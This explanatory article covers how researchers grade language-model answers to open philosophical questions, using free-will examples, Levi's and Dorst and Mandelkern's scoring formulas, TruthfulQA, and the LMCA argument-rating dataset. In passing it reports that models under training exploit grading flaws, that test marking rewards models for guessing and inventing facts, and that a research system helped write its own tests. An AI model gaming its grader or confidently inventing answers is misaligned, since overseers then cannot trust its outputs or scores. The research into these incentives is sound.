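# Grading AI answers to open philosophical questions

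## What there is to grade when no answer key exists

Grading AI answers to open philosophical questions means scoring what large language models (the systems behind chatbots like ChatGPT and Claude) write about subjects such as free will, consciousness and the foundations of ethics. These questions have no answer key like the one a teacher uses to mark arithmetic, because few of philosophy's large debates have ended in agreement. Researchers still score the answers and rank models by the scores, and AI developers can use similar scores to train new models. But the graders may be unreliable, and the grading may push models towards cautious answers that say very little or bold answers that claim more than anyone can support.

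### Open questions

A question can lack a known answer without being open. *A dataset of rated conceptual arguments* (Cooper, Oesterheld and colleagues, 2025) uses "conceptual" for questions that people can make progress on by considering and debating arguments, even though nobody has realistic access to a correct answer or a widely accepted method for settling them. Floridi (2013), in *What Is a Philosophical Question?*, calls much the same questions "open" but defines them a little more strictly. He says informed, rational and honest people can still disagree about an open question even when they have every relevant observation and calculation.

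In Floridi's example, Alice and Bob are planning a party. If Alice asks how many people are coming and Bob answers "eight", she has no reason to ask again. But if she asks why they should hold the party on Saturday, she can still sensibly ask "yes, but why Saturday?" after he has given her every fact about the guests and the chairs.

Mathematics is the clearest contrast. In September 2025 Cooper and colleagues listed the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about prime numbers, as a non-conceptual question, although nobody then knew the answer. In November 2026 the mathematician Levent Alpöge proved it with the help of Anthropic's model Claude. Mint's *Two separate maths groups confirm Anthropic’s Levent Alpöge solved the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) reports that the proof was 17 million lines of Lean, a language in which a computer checks each step, and that the Lean community certified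 it within about a day. The checkers needed no opinion on whether the hypothesis was plausible. Empirical questions are similar. Toxicologists may not know whether a compound causes cancer, but they broadly agree on which studies would show whether it does.

Many real problems combine open questions with questions that can be settled. For example, someone designing a voting system can use logic to check whether a set of rules contradicts itself, but which properties the system ought to have is an open question.

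### Three answers about free will

One open question a grader might face is "Does determinism rule out free will?" The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Arguments for Incompatibilism* (2003) describes determinism as, roughly, the claim that facts about the past, together with the laws of nature, determine everything that happens, including every choice. Incompatibilists hold that if determinism is true, nobody has free will, while compatibilists deny that this follows. A less common position, impossibilism, is that creatures like us could not have free will whether or not determinism is true. Whether determinism is true is a separate and partly empirical question, and physicists and philosophers still dispute what quantum physics implies about it.

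Here is an invented answer of the bland kind:

> This is one of the deepest questions in philosophy. Much may depend on what we mean by free will, and thoughtful people have reached different conclusions. There are important considerations on both sides.

One that takes a qualified position and gives a reason:

> Determinism probably doesn't rule out free choice. The usual argument that it does assumes that a free choice requires the ability to choose otherwise. But when we ask whether someone acted freely, we mostly want to know whether she acted for her own reasons and without compulsion, and she can do that even if determinism is true. This answer fails if freedom also requires her to be the ultimate source of those reasons.

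And one that overreaches:

> Yes. Physics has proved that earlier events fix everything we do. No one has ever been able to act differently, so free will is an illusion and nobody deserves praise or blame.

The bland answer is almost certainly true, and it is compatible with all three positions. The overreaching answer starts from a claim about physics that physicists have not established. It then assumes that freedom requires the ability to act differently, which many compatibilists reject. It also moves from free will to praise and blame without argument, although some philosophers deny free will and still accept praise and blame. Its "yes" may still be correct, since serious philosophers defend incompatibilism.

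### What a grade can be about

A grader might score only the **bottom-line answer**, meaning the conclusion. An incompatibilist who did so would rank the overreaching answer above the qualified one, and a compatibilist would reverse the order. The bland answer has almost no conclusion to score, but a grader who asks only how likely an answer is to be true will still rate it highly. Some philosophers have therefore proposed formulas that weigh how much an answer says against how plausible it is.

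Scoring the **quality of the arguments** avoids some of this trouble. Cooper and colleagues claim that arguments are easier and less contentious to evaluate than conclusions, especially when the grader can see what they respond to. Suppose Alice proposes utilitarianism, the theory that the right act is the one with the best consequences for everyone's welfare, and Bob objects that it fails when the amounts of welfare are infinite. If Alice has limited her proposal to finite cases, a grader doesn't need to decide whether utilitarianism is true to see that Bob's objection is nearly irrelevant. Cooper and colleagues concede that they have little theoretical justification for their claim. Their evidence is that opposing sides in philosophy often recognise the same arguments as important, and that textbooks mostly teach arguments.

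The free will debate contains an argument that failed on grounds independent of its conclusion. Earlier compatibilists held that "she could have done otherwise" just means "she would have done otherwise if she had wanted to". The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Compatibilism* (2004) gives a counterexample. Danielle is psychologically incapable of wanting to touch a blond dog. Offered a blond puppy and a black one, she picks up the black one. She would have picked up the blond puppy if she had wanted to, yet she was not able to pick it up. An essay that relied on the old definition and ignored such cases would deserve a lower mark even from a compatibilist. The qualified answer above also has a weakness, because a person who is hallucinating may act for her own reasons and without compulsion, yet hardly acts freely.

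The blogger Bentham's Bulldog, in *Can AI do philosophy?*, likewise wants philosophers to grade AI systems on their reasoning and skill, not on whether the grader agrees with them, but adds that a sufficiently wrong conclusion is evidence of bad reasoning. The essay also raises the problem that an ideal Kantian and an ideal utilitarian might argue equally well, so graders could give both perfect marks for argument and still not know which to believe.

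Graders need more than one answer to judge the **consistency of the answerer's views**. Suppose a model, asked in separate conversations, gives a probability of 0.4 that determinism rules out free will, and 0.5 that determinism is true and rules out free will. The second claim includes the first, so it cannot be more probable. Cooper, Oesterheld and colleagues (2026), in *Introducing the Conceptual Reasoning Index*, treat such failures as a good sign that nobody should trust the model's reasoning on those questions by default. Consistency is weaker evidence of good reasoning, because a model that always gave the bland answer might never contradict itself, and Bentham's Bulldog notes that reflection can make a set of beliefs coherent while leaving wrong starting points in place.

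Finally, a grader can consider the **value of the text to a reader**, which depends on the reader. Someone new to the subject may learn from the bland answer that the meaning of "free will" matters, but a legislator rewriting the criminal law gets nothing from it. The value may even depend on who wrote the text. In *Filosoofia automatiseerimisest*, a commentary for Estonian radio, Laas compares ChatGPT and Epicurus giving the same advice, that pleasure is the meaning of life. Laas argues that Epicurus wrote from the experience of a mortal creature like the reader, which gives some hope that the advice will work in practice. A grader who doesn't know who wrote the text cannot score this kind of value.

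### Who grades, and for what purpose

Experts are the most obvious graders, but also the slowest. Cooper and colleagues took 5 to 15 minutes on average to rate one criticism of a short text. The philosopher Daniel Greco has done paid work for AI companies that involves looking for philosophical blunders. In an essay excerpted in Leiter Reports' *Philosopher Daniel Greco is training AI systems to replace him* (2026), he says that finding an error in a leading model's answers now takes hours and typically a misleading prompt.

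Lay raters cost less than experts. Crowd workers rated the arguments in several older collections, including those connected with IBM's Project Debater, a system built to debate people, but those arguments were only one or two sentences long. On longer philosophical answers, a lay rater may well miss what an expert would catch, such as the false claim about physics in the overreaching answer.

An AI judge is a language model instructed to score or compare answers, usually with a written rubric that defines what to score and what each score means. Cooper and colleagues have one model write a new objection to a text. They then give a second model the rubric and the existing objections with their human ratings, and ask it to rate the new one. A reward model, by contrast, is trained to predict raters' preferences from many pairs of answers, each marked with the one raters preferred. Developers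 then adjust a language model so that its answers earn higher scores from the reward model. If raters liked confident prose, the reward model will probably learn that preference along with their others.

People use the grades from all these graders in three ways, each more demanding than the last. Comparing models requires only that better answers tend to score higher. Cooper and colleagues' Conceptual Reasoning Index ranks models this way, and *A Request from an AI* (Weinberg 2026) describes a competition for AI-written philosophy essays whose organisers want to gauge what AI can do in a way that philosophers can inspect. Training requires more, because a model under training will exploit any flaw in the grading that raises its score. Deciding whether to rely on a model requires still more, because the best model in a ranking may still be too poor to trust.

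How well any of this works depends partly on whether people can recognise good philosophy. Bentham's Bulldog thinks they can recognise work somewhat better than their own, since it is easier to tell that Derek Parfit, a celebrated moral philosopher, wrote excellent philosophy than to write like him. Human philosophers could therefore grade models up to a standard somewhat above their own, and those models could grade the next generation. Wei Dai, in *AI doing philosophy = AI generating hands?*, is much less hopeful. When early image generators drew hands with six fingers, anyone could see the mistake, so developers got quick feedback. Philosophy has no comparably easy check. A commenter on Dai's post warned of philosophy that "merely looks good", and saw this as one instance of a general problem with training on human ratings. The two views do not directly contradict each other, because philosophy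 can be easier to judge than to write and still be hard to judge. But for models to grade their successors, judging must remain easier than writing at every generation, and nobody has shown that it does.

### Measuring agreement between graders

When there is no answer key, the usual way to check a grader is to compare its scores with someone else's. Most of these comparisons use one of two statistics.

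Correlation measures whether two sets of scores rise and fall together, on a scale from −1 to 1. A correlation of 1 means the scores lie on a rising straight line when plotted against each other, and 0 means they show no straight-line pattern. If an expert scores four answers 2, 4, 6 and 8, an AI judge that scores them 5, 6, 7 and 8 has a correlation of 1 with the expert, even though it gave the worst answer 5 points instead of 2. A judge that scores them 6, 5, 8 and 7 has a correlation of 0.6. The calculation starts with how far each score is above or below that grader's own average. It multiplies the two graders' distances for each answer, adds the products to get 6, and divides by 10, the highest total possible with scores spread out this much. Correlation therefore reflects differences in ordering and spacing but ignores general leniency.

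Cohen's kappa measures how much two graders agree when they sort answers into categories, such as pass and fail, and corrects for the agreement expected by chance. Suppose two graders each pass 80 of 100 answers and give the same verdict on 80. If they had chosen which answers to pass at random, they would both have passed an answer 64% of the time (0.8 × 0.8) and both failed it 4% of the time (0.2 × 0.2), for 68% agreement by chance. Kappa divides the agreement beyond chance by the maximum possible agreement beyond chance, which here gives (0.80 − 0.68) / (1 − 0.68), or about 0.38. A grader who passed every answer without reading it would also agree with either of them on 80 answers, but kappa would be 0.

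Neither number measures truth. Two philosophers from the same school may agree closely and share a mistake.

### The case for grading, and a doubt about it

Much of the recent interest comes from people who want AI to help with the risks of AI. Cooper and colleagues argue that many of the necessary tasks, such as working out how to govern advanced systems, offer no practical empirical feedback and require the kind of argument used in philosophy. Models tend to be weaker at such tasks because current training depends on abundant data and reliable feedback. Developers also cannot improve these abilities without a way to measure them.

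In *Building AIs that do human-like philosophy*, Carlsmith (2026) argues that philosophers take concepts people apply confidently to familiar cases and work out how to extend them to strange ones. Advanced AI systems will have to do this constantly, for instance when deciding what counts as manipulating someone who understands far less than the system does. Carlsmith thinks there may be no objectively correct way to extend the concept, but that people may still care a great deal how it is done. If so, the grader is partly judging whether an answer reasons in a human way, rather than whether it matches a hidden fact. But he adds that an AI system doesn't need subtle philosophy to see that it should not kill people or lie about its motives, and that many philosophical errors do no lasting damage.

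*Building AI That Can Do Philosophy Better Than Us* (Clay, 2026) describes a system meant to supply "philosophy on demand" for more immediate decisions. In its example, a research system has helped write the tests it must pass, and the laboratory that runs it has to decide how far to let it act alone.

Impressions of how good the models are differ widely. Greco asked a leading model what problems arise from combining a functionalist theory of mind with the argument that the world shows evidence of a designer. He thought the reply was better than he would expect from his graduate students. A reader commenting on Leiter Reports, who had typically tested only the free version of Claude, found that its first answers seemed reasonable but did not hold up under questioning. The two reports are hard to compare because they involve different models and questions. Common grading is meant to make such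 comparisons possible.

Some philosophers have a more basic objection. Justin Weinberg, who introduced Clay's article on the philosophy site Daily Nous, doubts the "answer-based conception of philosophy" behind it and the drive for philosophical efficiency. On a view associated with Wittgenstein, philosophy clears up confusions in language rather than establishing theses, so a grader looking for a well-supported thesis would be looking for the wrong thing. A small study suggests that such reservations can grow with experience. Weinberg (2026), in *A Failure of Expectation Calibration*, reports that researchers followed 16 philosophy scholars for three years and had them assess anonymised answers. As the participants came to recognise the formal competence of AI, they drew sharper limits around what they regarded as genuinely philosophical thinking. This may be because they saw more clearly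 what the answers lacked, or because they changed their standard once AI had met it.

Laas objects that solving problems has only ever been part of philosophy. Socrates, for example, questioned people in the marketplace to make them doubt what they thought they knew. People also want understanding, and without it nobody can take responsibility when a solution goes wrong. A legislator who adopted the qualified answer about free will because it had scored well, without understanding the reason given for it, could not defend it.

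## The theory of weighing informativeness against plausibility

A grader who scores bottom-line answers has to decide how much credit to give an answer for being definite. A model graded only on plausibility would do best by committing itself to nothing, because removing a claim from an answer never makes the answer less likely to be true. "People have free will" is at least as probable as "people have free will, and would have it even if determinism were true", and "either people have free will or they don't" is certain to be true.

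A grade cannot rest on informativeness alone either. If a grader only counts how many rival answers a reply rules out, every fully specific reply gets the same mark, however implausible it is. A self-contradictory reply scores even higher, because it rules out every answer, including the true one. The philosopher Isaac Levi (2005) concludes in *Degrees of Belief* that people who cared only about avoiding error would never add to their beliefs, and that people who cared only about information would end up contradicting themselves.

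### Popper's case for bold claims

Karl Popper, a twentieth-century philosopher of science, thought scientists should prefer informative theories. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Karl Popper* explains that, for him, the more content a theory has, the less probable it is. A forecast of rain on Friday and sun on Saturday contains more information than a forecast of rain on Friday, and is less likely to come true. But a theory with more content also makes more predictions, which gives experimenters more chances to show that it is wrong. Popper wanted scientists to propose bold theories and then try hard to refute them.

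Only part of this argument applies to philosophy. Boldness is useful in science because tests eliminate many of the bold theories that are false, but Popper thought that no observation could refute a theory like determinism. He held that people could still criticise such theories by asking whether they solve the problems that led someone to propose them. Kant, for instance, accepted determinism about the physical world because he thought it followed from Newton's physics, so a critic can ask whether it does. Such criticism is useful, but it rarely refutes a theory conclusively. A grader who rewards boldness in philosophy therefore has less protection against error than the scientists Popper described.

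Popper also tried to define what makes one theory closer to the truth than another when both may be false. A successful definition would help graders give a detailed answer with one mistake more credit than an answer that is wrong throughout. Popper compared the true and false statements that follow from each theory. Roughly, a theory is closer to the truth if it has more true consequences and no additional false ones, or fewer false consequences and no fewer true ones.

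In 1974 David Miller and Pavel Tichý independently showed that this definition can never rank one false theory above another. If a false theory has a true consequence that its rival lacks, joining that consequence with "and" to any of the theory's false consequences gives a false consequence that the rival also lacks. A false theory therefore can't have more true consequences than its rival without also having more false ones. Popper accepted the result, but replied that closeness to the truth might make sense only relative to a particular problem, and that people could use the idea to compare theories without an exact definition.

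### Levi's rule

Levi treats choosing an answer as a decision with two goals, avoiding error and gaining information. The inquirer first lists rival answers, exactly one of which is true. A reply, h, may pick one rival or leave several open. P(h) is the probability that h is true, and M(h) measures how much h leaves open. If all the rivals count equally, M(h) is the share of them that h leaves open, so a reply that picks one rival out of four has an M of 0.25. The informational value of h is 1 − M(h).

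Now give avoiding error a weight of α and information a weight of 1 − α. The expected value of h is α·P(h) + (1 − α)·(1 − M(h)). Dividing by α and dropping a constant does not change which reply comes out on top, and it leaves

P(h) − q·M(h), where q = (1 − α)/α.

The number q measures the inquirer's boldness. Levi keeps q between 0 and 1 so that no false reply, however informative, is worth more than a true one. Each rival that a reply leaves open adds its probability to the reply's total and subtracts q times its M. The inquirer should therefore reject a rival when its probability is below q times its M, and keep it otherwise. If there are four rivals with equal M and q is 1, the inquirer should reject every rival with a probability below 0.25.

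Levi measures content and plausibility with separate probabilities, M and P, whereas Popper uses the same probabilities for both. If M were the same as P, the formula would reduce to (1 − q)·P(h), and for any q below 1 the reply that ruled nothing out would always score highest. M can also treat rivals unequally, because Levi lets the inquirer set it by simplicity, explanatory power, or even fit with a theological or political agenda. This freedom is risky for a grader, since personal taste can affect the mark through M before anyone considers whether the answer is likely to be true.

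Olsson (2006), in *Potential Answers*, objects that a reply like "A or B" is often not an answer. In his example, someone who wants to know whether a liquid will turn red, white or blue learns that it will be red or white, and still wants to know which. Olsson suggests that "red or white" answers a more modest question, namely what is the strongest conclusion the present evidence allows. He quotes Levi's defence that suspension of judgement can be partial, and that anyone who insists on a definite conclusion should have to show why it serves the inquiry better. Olsson finds this compelling as an account of what an inquirer may accept, but not of what answers the question. He allows that "red or white" is a partial answer because it rules out blue, but "red, white or blue" isn't even a partial answer because it rules out none of the three.

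The wording of a task can determine which of these questions a model is answering. If the task is to say which view of free will is correct, a grader can fairly deduct marks for leaving two views open, but leaving two open may be exactly right if the task is to state the strongest conclusion the arguments support.

### Good guesses

*Good Guesses* (Dorst and Mandelkern 2021) begins with how people guess. Latif has offers from four law schools. Of past applicants with the same choice, 38% went to Yale, 30% to Harvard, 20% to Stanford and 12% to NYU. "Yale" is a natural guess about where he will go, and so is "Yale or Harvard". "Not Yale" is an odd guess, although at 62% it is much more likely to be true than "Yale". "Yale, Stanford or NYU" is also odd, although at 70% it is slightly more likely than "Yale or Harvard" at 68%.

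They conclude that a good guess never includes one option while leaving out a more likely one. It also adds nothing irrelevant to the question. "Yale, and it's cold in London today" contains more information than "Yale", but nothing more about where Latif will study. A grader who followed this principle would give a long philosophical answer no credit for facts that don't bear on the choice between rival answers.

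Their formula for the expected value of a guess is

P(h)·J^Q,

where Q is the share of rivals that h rules out and J, which must be at least 1, is the weight on informativeness. A false guess is worth 0 and a true one is worth J^Q. If J is 1, all true guesses are worth the same, and the safest guess wins. As J grows, the gap in value between a specific truth and a vague one widens. A true guess that ruled out nearly all of a very long list of rivals would be worth nearly J times as much as one that ruled out none. In Latif's case "Yale" becomes the best guess only when J passes 10.25.

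Dorst and Mandelkern treat any value of J from 1 upwards as reasonable, so their theory excludes foolish guesses but allows both cautious and bold ones. That is sensible for someone forming an opinion, but a grader who has to rank answers needs a particular value, which the theory doesn't provide. Linnemann and Azhar (2024), in *Better permissible guesses*, offer a simpler account that also weighs a guess's probability against how many answers it rules out. They draw on how scientists handle such trade-offs instead of on epistemic utility theory, the decision theory of true and false beliefs that Dorst and Mandelkern build on.

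Dorst and Mandelkern also use their account to explain why people in experiments sometimes rate "A and B" as more probable than A alone, even though it can't be. On their account, these people are rating how good each statement would be as a guess, and a more detailed statement can be a better guess. If that is right, graders told to score only plausibility may also be giving credit for detail without noticing.

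### Four answers about free will

The two formulas are easiest to compare on one example. Suppose the question is whether people have free will and whether that depends on determinism. There are four possible answers, with probabilities invented for illustration:

- **Free either way** (0.60): people have free will, and would have it even if determinism were true.
- **Free only without determinism** (0.20): people have free will, but would not if determinism were true.
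- **Unfree because of determinism** (0.12): people lack free will, but would have it if determinism were false.
- **Unfree either way** (0.08): people lack free will, and would lack it even if determinism were false.

A reply can name one of these or leave several open. The most probable reply that leaves two open is "people have free will", which covers the first two. The most probable reply that leaves three open is "anything but unfree either way". The empty answer, "one of the four", rules out nothing. The table gives each reply's score, with the highest in each column in bold.

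| Reply | Probability | J = 1 | J = 2 | J = 10 | q = 0.2 | q = 0.5 | q = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Free either way | 0.60 | 0.60 | 1.01 | **3.37** | 0.55 | 0.475 | **0.35** |
| People have free will | 0.80 | 0.80 | **1.13** | 2.53 | 0.70 | **0.55** | 0.30 |
| Anything but unfree either way | 0.92 | 0.92 | 1.09 | 1.64 | 0.77 | 0.545 | 0.17 |
| One of the four | 1.00 | **1.00** | 1.00 | 1.00 | **0.80** | 0.50 | 0.00 |

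With J = 2, for example, the answer "people have free will" rules out half the rivals and scores 0.80 × 2^0.5, or 1.13. Under Levi's rule with q = 0.5, the same answer scores 0.80 − 0.5 × 0.5, or 0.55.

The columns have the same probabilities and differ only in the weight on informativeness. The empty answer wins when J = 1 or q = 0.2, "people have free will" wins when J = 2 or q = 0.5, and the single most probable answer wins when J = 10 or q = 1. The reply that leaves three rivals open wins when J is between about 1.40 and 1.75 or q is between 0.32 and 0.48. Two graders who agreed completely about free will could therefore reward very different answers, with one training models to be bland and the other training them to commit themselves.

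The weight J at which a bold answer becomes the best reply also depends on how far ahead the leading answer is. "Free either way" becomes the best reply once J passes 3.16, whereas the threshold for "Yale" was 10.25, because 0.60 is a much stronger lead than 0.38.

The formulas differ more in how they treat answers that are not the best. With q = 1, "unfree either way" scores 0.08 − 0.25, or −0.17, under Levi's rule. A self-contradictory reply scores 0, because its probability is 0 and it rules out every possibility. Dorst and Mandelkern raise this problem against Levi, using the example of Latif. It matters little to an inquirer who only wants the best answer, but a grader ranking essays by Levi's rule would have to place an incoherent one above a coherent defence of an unpopular view. Dorst and Mandelkern's own formula gives the contradiction 0 and every answer that might be true more than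 0.

Levi also disagrees with Dorst and Mandelkern about the value of false answers. Suppose people are unfree either way. With q = 1, Levi's rule gives "free either way" a final score of −0.25 and "people have free will" a score of −0.50, so the vaguer error scores lower. Dorst and Mandelkern give both 0. They argue that if Latif goes to Stanford, the guesses "Yale" and "Yale or Harvard" were equally far from the truth. Their rule seems better for a grader, since it is hard to see why a wrong answer should get extra marks for being specific.

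### How finely to divide the rivals

Philosophical essays don't come with a list of rival answers, so the grader has to write one, and how the grader divides the answers can change which one wins. Suppose a specialist splits the answer that people are unfree either way into seven answers, one for each possible reason. There are now ten rivals, and the seven new ones share the old answer's probability of 0.08, even though nobody has learned anything about free will.

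With unlikely rivals added to bring J to 10, "free either way" scores 0.60 × 10^0.9, or 4.77, and "People have free will" overtakes it with 0.80 × 10^0.8, or 5.05. The vaguer answer now wins because leaving a second rival open gives up only a tenth of the list instead of a quarter. Levi's rule with q = 1 and equal weights shifts to an even vaguer answer, "anything but unfree either way", because it now keeps every rival with a probability of at least 0.10.

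A coarser question can also favour vagueness. With four rivals and J = 2, "free either way" scores 1.01, just above the empty answer. If the question is only whether "free either way" is correct, the same claim rules out one of two rivals and scores 0.85, which is below the empty answer.

To limit the problem under Levi's rule, the grader can let the seven new rivals share the weight of 0.25 that the old one had, and "free either way" wins again. But then the grader must judge which answers are separate and which are variants of one view, and philosophers disagree about that as well. Another repair is to replace Q in Dorst and Mandelkern's formula with the logarithm of the ratio of the total number of rivals to the number left open. Splitting up a rival that two replies both rule out then doesn't change which reply scores higher.

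With this repair, no value of J makes "one of the first two" the best reply when three rivals have probabilities of 0.50, 0.26 and 0.24. Dorst and Mandelkern think a guesser should always be free to choose how many rivals to leave open, and their original formula allows this. A grader may not need this freedom, because keeping one of two almost equally likely rivals and discarding the other seems rather arbitrary.

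The best guess can also depend on how the question is phrased. Suppose "free either way" had a probability of only 0.40 and the other three answers had 0.20 each. The best single answer to "which of the four is correct?" would be "free either way", but the best answer to "is it free either way?" would be no. Dorst and Mandelkern accept this because they hold that a guess is always about a particular question. *A puzzle about guessing and inquiry* (2024) argues that rational inquirers should keep such guesses coherent, and that a familiar appeal to context does not remove the conflict. A grader who put both questions to the same model might wrongly take its two answers as a sign of careless reasoning.

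Hedges are a problem for both formulas. Read literally, "perhaps people are free either way" rules out nothing, so it should score the same as the empty answer, but most readers would take it as tentative support for that view. A grader has to choose between these readings before applying either formula.

### TruthfulQA and right-or-wrong marking

The same trade-off arises in testing AI on questions with settled answers. TruthfulQA, a test published in 2021, contains questions that tend to elicit popular misconceptions. It counts an answer as truthful if it asserts nothing false, so "no comment" passes. It scores informativeness separately so that a model that always declines to answer doesn't look like the best one.

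Two scores give the reader more information than one, but ranking models still requires combining them. One obvious method is to count only the answers that are both true and informative. An error and "no comment" would then both score zero, so an unsure model would lose nothing by guessing.

Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025), in *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, argue that most AI testing creates this incentive. They asked a leading open-source model for Kalai's birthday and told it to answer only if it knew. In three attempts it gave three different dates, all wrong. Yet on a test that gives one point for a correct answer and none for anything else, guessing scores better on average than admitting ignorance, because a random date has about a 1 in 365 chance of being right. The same holds for every question the model has any chance of getting right.

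Kalai and colleagues examined ten popular tests. Nine marked answers as right or wrong and gave no credit for "I don't know". In the tenth, WildBench, a language model grades answers on a scale from 1 to 10, but they note that its rubric may still score "I don't know" below a fair answer that contains invented facts.

They argue that adding more tests for invented facts would not fix this as long as the tests developers care about most still reward guessing. They propose changing how those tests are marked. Each question would include a confidence threshold, t, and an instruction to answer only if the model's confidence is above t. A correct answer would earn 1 point, "I don't know" would earn 0, and a wrong answer would lose t/(1 − t) points.

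With this penalty, the model maximizes its expected score by following the threshold. If its answer has a probability p of being correct, the expected score is p − (1 − p)·t/(1 − t), which is above 0 exactly when p is above t. A threshold of 0.5 means a penalty of 1 point, 0.75 means 3 points and 0.9 means 9. Some school and university entrance exams have used similar penalties to discourage low-confidence guesses.

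Suppose a marker knew the truth about free will and set t at 0.75. A model with the probabilities in the worked example would expect to lose 0.6 points by answering "free either way" and to gain 0.2 by answering "people have free will". Between these two answers, the threshold works much like a low value of J, steering the model towards a claim it can support. But every correct answer earns one point, regardless of how much information it gives, so the model would expect to score higher with even less informative answers. "Anything but unfree either way" would gain 0.68 on average, and "one of the four" would earn the full point if the marker accepted it as correct.

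This is only a minor problem with birthdays, because the question asks for a day and a month, and nobody would accept "some time this year". On an open question, the marker would need a measure of informativeness as well as a penalty. Most of Kalai and colleagues' examples are single factual questions. They say a longer response could count as an error if it contained any falsehood, but that considering how many it contained would be more natural.

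Stating the threshold openly would be useful in philosophy too. Kalai and colleagues point out that when the threshold is hidden, no model can be best at every level of caution unless it is always right, whereas one model can adapt to any threshold stated in its instructions. A grader of philosophical answers could tell the model how confident it should be in a claim before making it, so that the model would not have to guess whether the grader prefers caution or boldness.

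### When the grader's opinion replaces the answer key

A grader can penalize mistakes only if they can tell which answers are mistakes. They can check an answer about Kalai's birthday by looking up the date, but there is nothing to look up for a question about free will. To use any of these formulas on such a question, the grader has to supply a probability, and the obvious source is their own opinion.

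Using a grader's estimate for P changes what the formula measures. In Dorst and Mandelkern's account, P is the guesser's own confidence, but the value of the guess depends on whether it is true. When a grader supplies P, the mark depends only on what the grader thinks, whether or not the answer is true.

Suppose a model has worked through the arguments and assigns a probability of 0.70 to "free only without determinism" and 0.15 to "free either way". With an answer key and J = 10, its expected score is 3.94 for the first answer and 0.84 for the second. If a grader with the probabilities in the worked example scores the answers instead, the first gets 1.12 and the second gets 3.37. The model can therefore triple its score by giving the answer the grader already considers more probable. A second grader with the opposite probabilities, 0.20 for "free either way" and 0.60 for "free only without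 determinism", would reverse the two scores.

Averaging the two graders' scores does not restore the link between score and truth. The average is 2.25 for either definite view and 2.53 for the vaguer "people have free will", on which the graders agree. So a divided panel can favour a vaguer answer even with a weight that makes each member favour a definite one.

None of this would matter if the grader's probabilities were reliable. We can check their reliability on questions with known answers, where about 60% of the claims that the grader gives a probability of 0.6 should be true. Nobody can run this check on open questions, and a grader that is reliable on factual questions may not be reliable on open ones.

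The grader could at least set the probability after reading the argument. If the model's case for "free only without determinism" raised the grader's probability from 0.20 to 0.50, its score would rise from 1.12 to 2.81. A good argument for an unpopular view would then get some credit. But a misleading argument that raised the probability by the same amount would get the same credit, and a grader who was certain from the start would not change the probability at all.

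Informativeness is easier to score fairly than plausibility. Once graders agree on a list of rival views, a compatibilist and an incompatibilist can count how many an answer rules out and get the same number.

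## Expert ratings of single arguments

The most developed attempt to grade arguments instead of conclusions is Language Model Conceptual Argumentation (LMCA), a dataset that Cooper and colleagues built at Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation. Each item pairs a position, which can be any claim or argument, with a critique meant to refute it. Experts rate the critique, usually without having to decide whether the position is true.

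Cooper and colleagues think that arguments are easier to judge than conclusions, especially in context, and that it sometimes helps to judge one quality at a time. For example, a rater who can't say whether a clear but minor objection is better than a muddled but important one may have no trouble scoring clarity and importance separately.

Their own difficulties with rating support the point about context. One position in the dataset holds that choosing a deaf embryo during IVF is morally similar to deafening a newborn baby. A critique appeals to person-affecting views, which roughly hold that an act is bad only if it is bad for someone in particular. Many people find such views compelling at first, but philosophers have serious arguments against them. A rater could fairly give the critique a high score for its initial appeal or a low one because of those arguments. If the position had discussed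 them, the rater would have known how much the critique needed to answer.

### What LMCA contains

The team's release announcement, *Conceptual reasoning dataset v0.1 available (AI for AI safety/AI for philosophy)*, describes positions ranging from a single line to essays of many pages. Eighteen come from DebateBench, a collection of transcribed competitive debates, and six from Catalan debates about surrogacy. A few items started as questions from the American law school admission test, which asks candidates what an argument assumes or what would refute it. One position is a blog post by Oesterheld. The topics include ethics, politics, decision theory and AI safety. The team cares most about the last two, but only a small minority of items concerned them at the time of the announcement.

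People wrote some of the critiques and language models wrote others. According to *Training a Conceptual Reasoning Judge*, a follow-up by the same project, AI judges filtered the model-written critiques before they entered the dataset. The experts then rated them by hand, which could take more than half an hour for a single critique.

The original paper describes 951 critiques of 442 positions, with 1,458 ratings from six experts. By August 2026 Cooper and colleagues had 1,461 critiques of 560 positions, with 2,140 ratings.

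### Strength and centrality

Raters give each critique seven scores between 0 and 1. Two of them, centrality and strength, together measure how much damage the critique does.

**Centrality** is how much weaker the position would be if the claims under attack were false. Suppose that, according to a position, X and Y each have an independent 50% chance of being true and either would make Z true, so Z has a 75% chance. A critique that attacks only X has a centrality of about 1/3, because if X is false, the chance of Z falls by a third, from 75% to 50%.

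**Strength** is how far the critique refutes the claims it attacks. Suppose the position is that an AI system's ability to remember everything makes it potentially very dangerous. The critique is that perfect memory doesn't necessarily make a system dangerous, and it includes an example of a harmless system with perfect memory. If the example works, the strength is high, but the centrality is very low because the position is only that such systems could be dangerous.

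Multiplying the two scores gives the proportion of the position that the critique refutes. A product of 0.25 means that someone who had found the position convincing should lose a quarter of their confidence in it. Multiplying also means that a critic can't gain by refuting a trivial point, or lose by adding a failed objection to a successful one. If a successful attack on X alone has a centrality of 0.6 and a strength of 1, adding a useless attack on Y might raise the centrality to 1, but it would lower the strength to 0.6, so the product would still be 0.6.

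Another reason to multiply is that raters often can't tell exactly which claim a critique is attacking. Cooper and colleagues give the example of approval voting, in which voters mark every candidate they approve of and the candidate with the most marks wins. Suppose a critique says that approval voting fails a certain criterion, that the criterion is extremely important, and that approval voting is therefore bad. The critique is right that approval voting fails the criterion, but the criterion isn't compelling.

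One rater might think the critique attacks the claim that approval voting is a good system. The whole position depends on that claim, so the rater gives a centrality of 1, but the critique barely damages it, so the strength is perhaps 0.1. Another rater might think the critique attacks the claim that approval voting meets the criterion. The critique completely refutes that claim, so the strength is 1, but little depends on it, so the centrality is 0.1. The two raters agree about what the critique achieves, and centrality times strength is 0.1 for both, but they differ by 0.9 on each score.

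The product doesn't settle every difficulty. One critique in the dataset, about approval voting, makes a correct point and then confuses it with a wrong example. Under the rubric, a wrong example shouldn't normally lower the strength unless it changes the critique's meaning. The raters disagreed about how much credit the opening point deserved. Cooper and colleagues often had this problem with model-written critiques, which sometimes seemed to make a correct point by accident and then showed that the model hadn't understood it.

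### The other five scores

**Correctness** is the proportion of the critique that is true, with more weight on its most central claims. If raters can't establish whether a claim is true, they use their own confidence that it is.

**Clarity** depends on whether a reader can understand the critique's argument with some effort, so a dense but rigorous proof can score 1.

**Dead weight** is the proportion of the text that doesn't argue, explain or give relevant information, so 0 is the best score. Long-winded explanations don't normally count as dead weight. Bad arguments don't count either, because they are attempts to argue.

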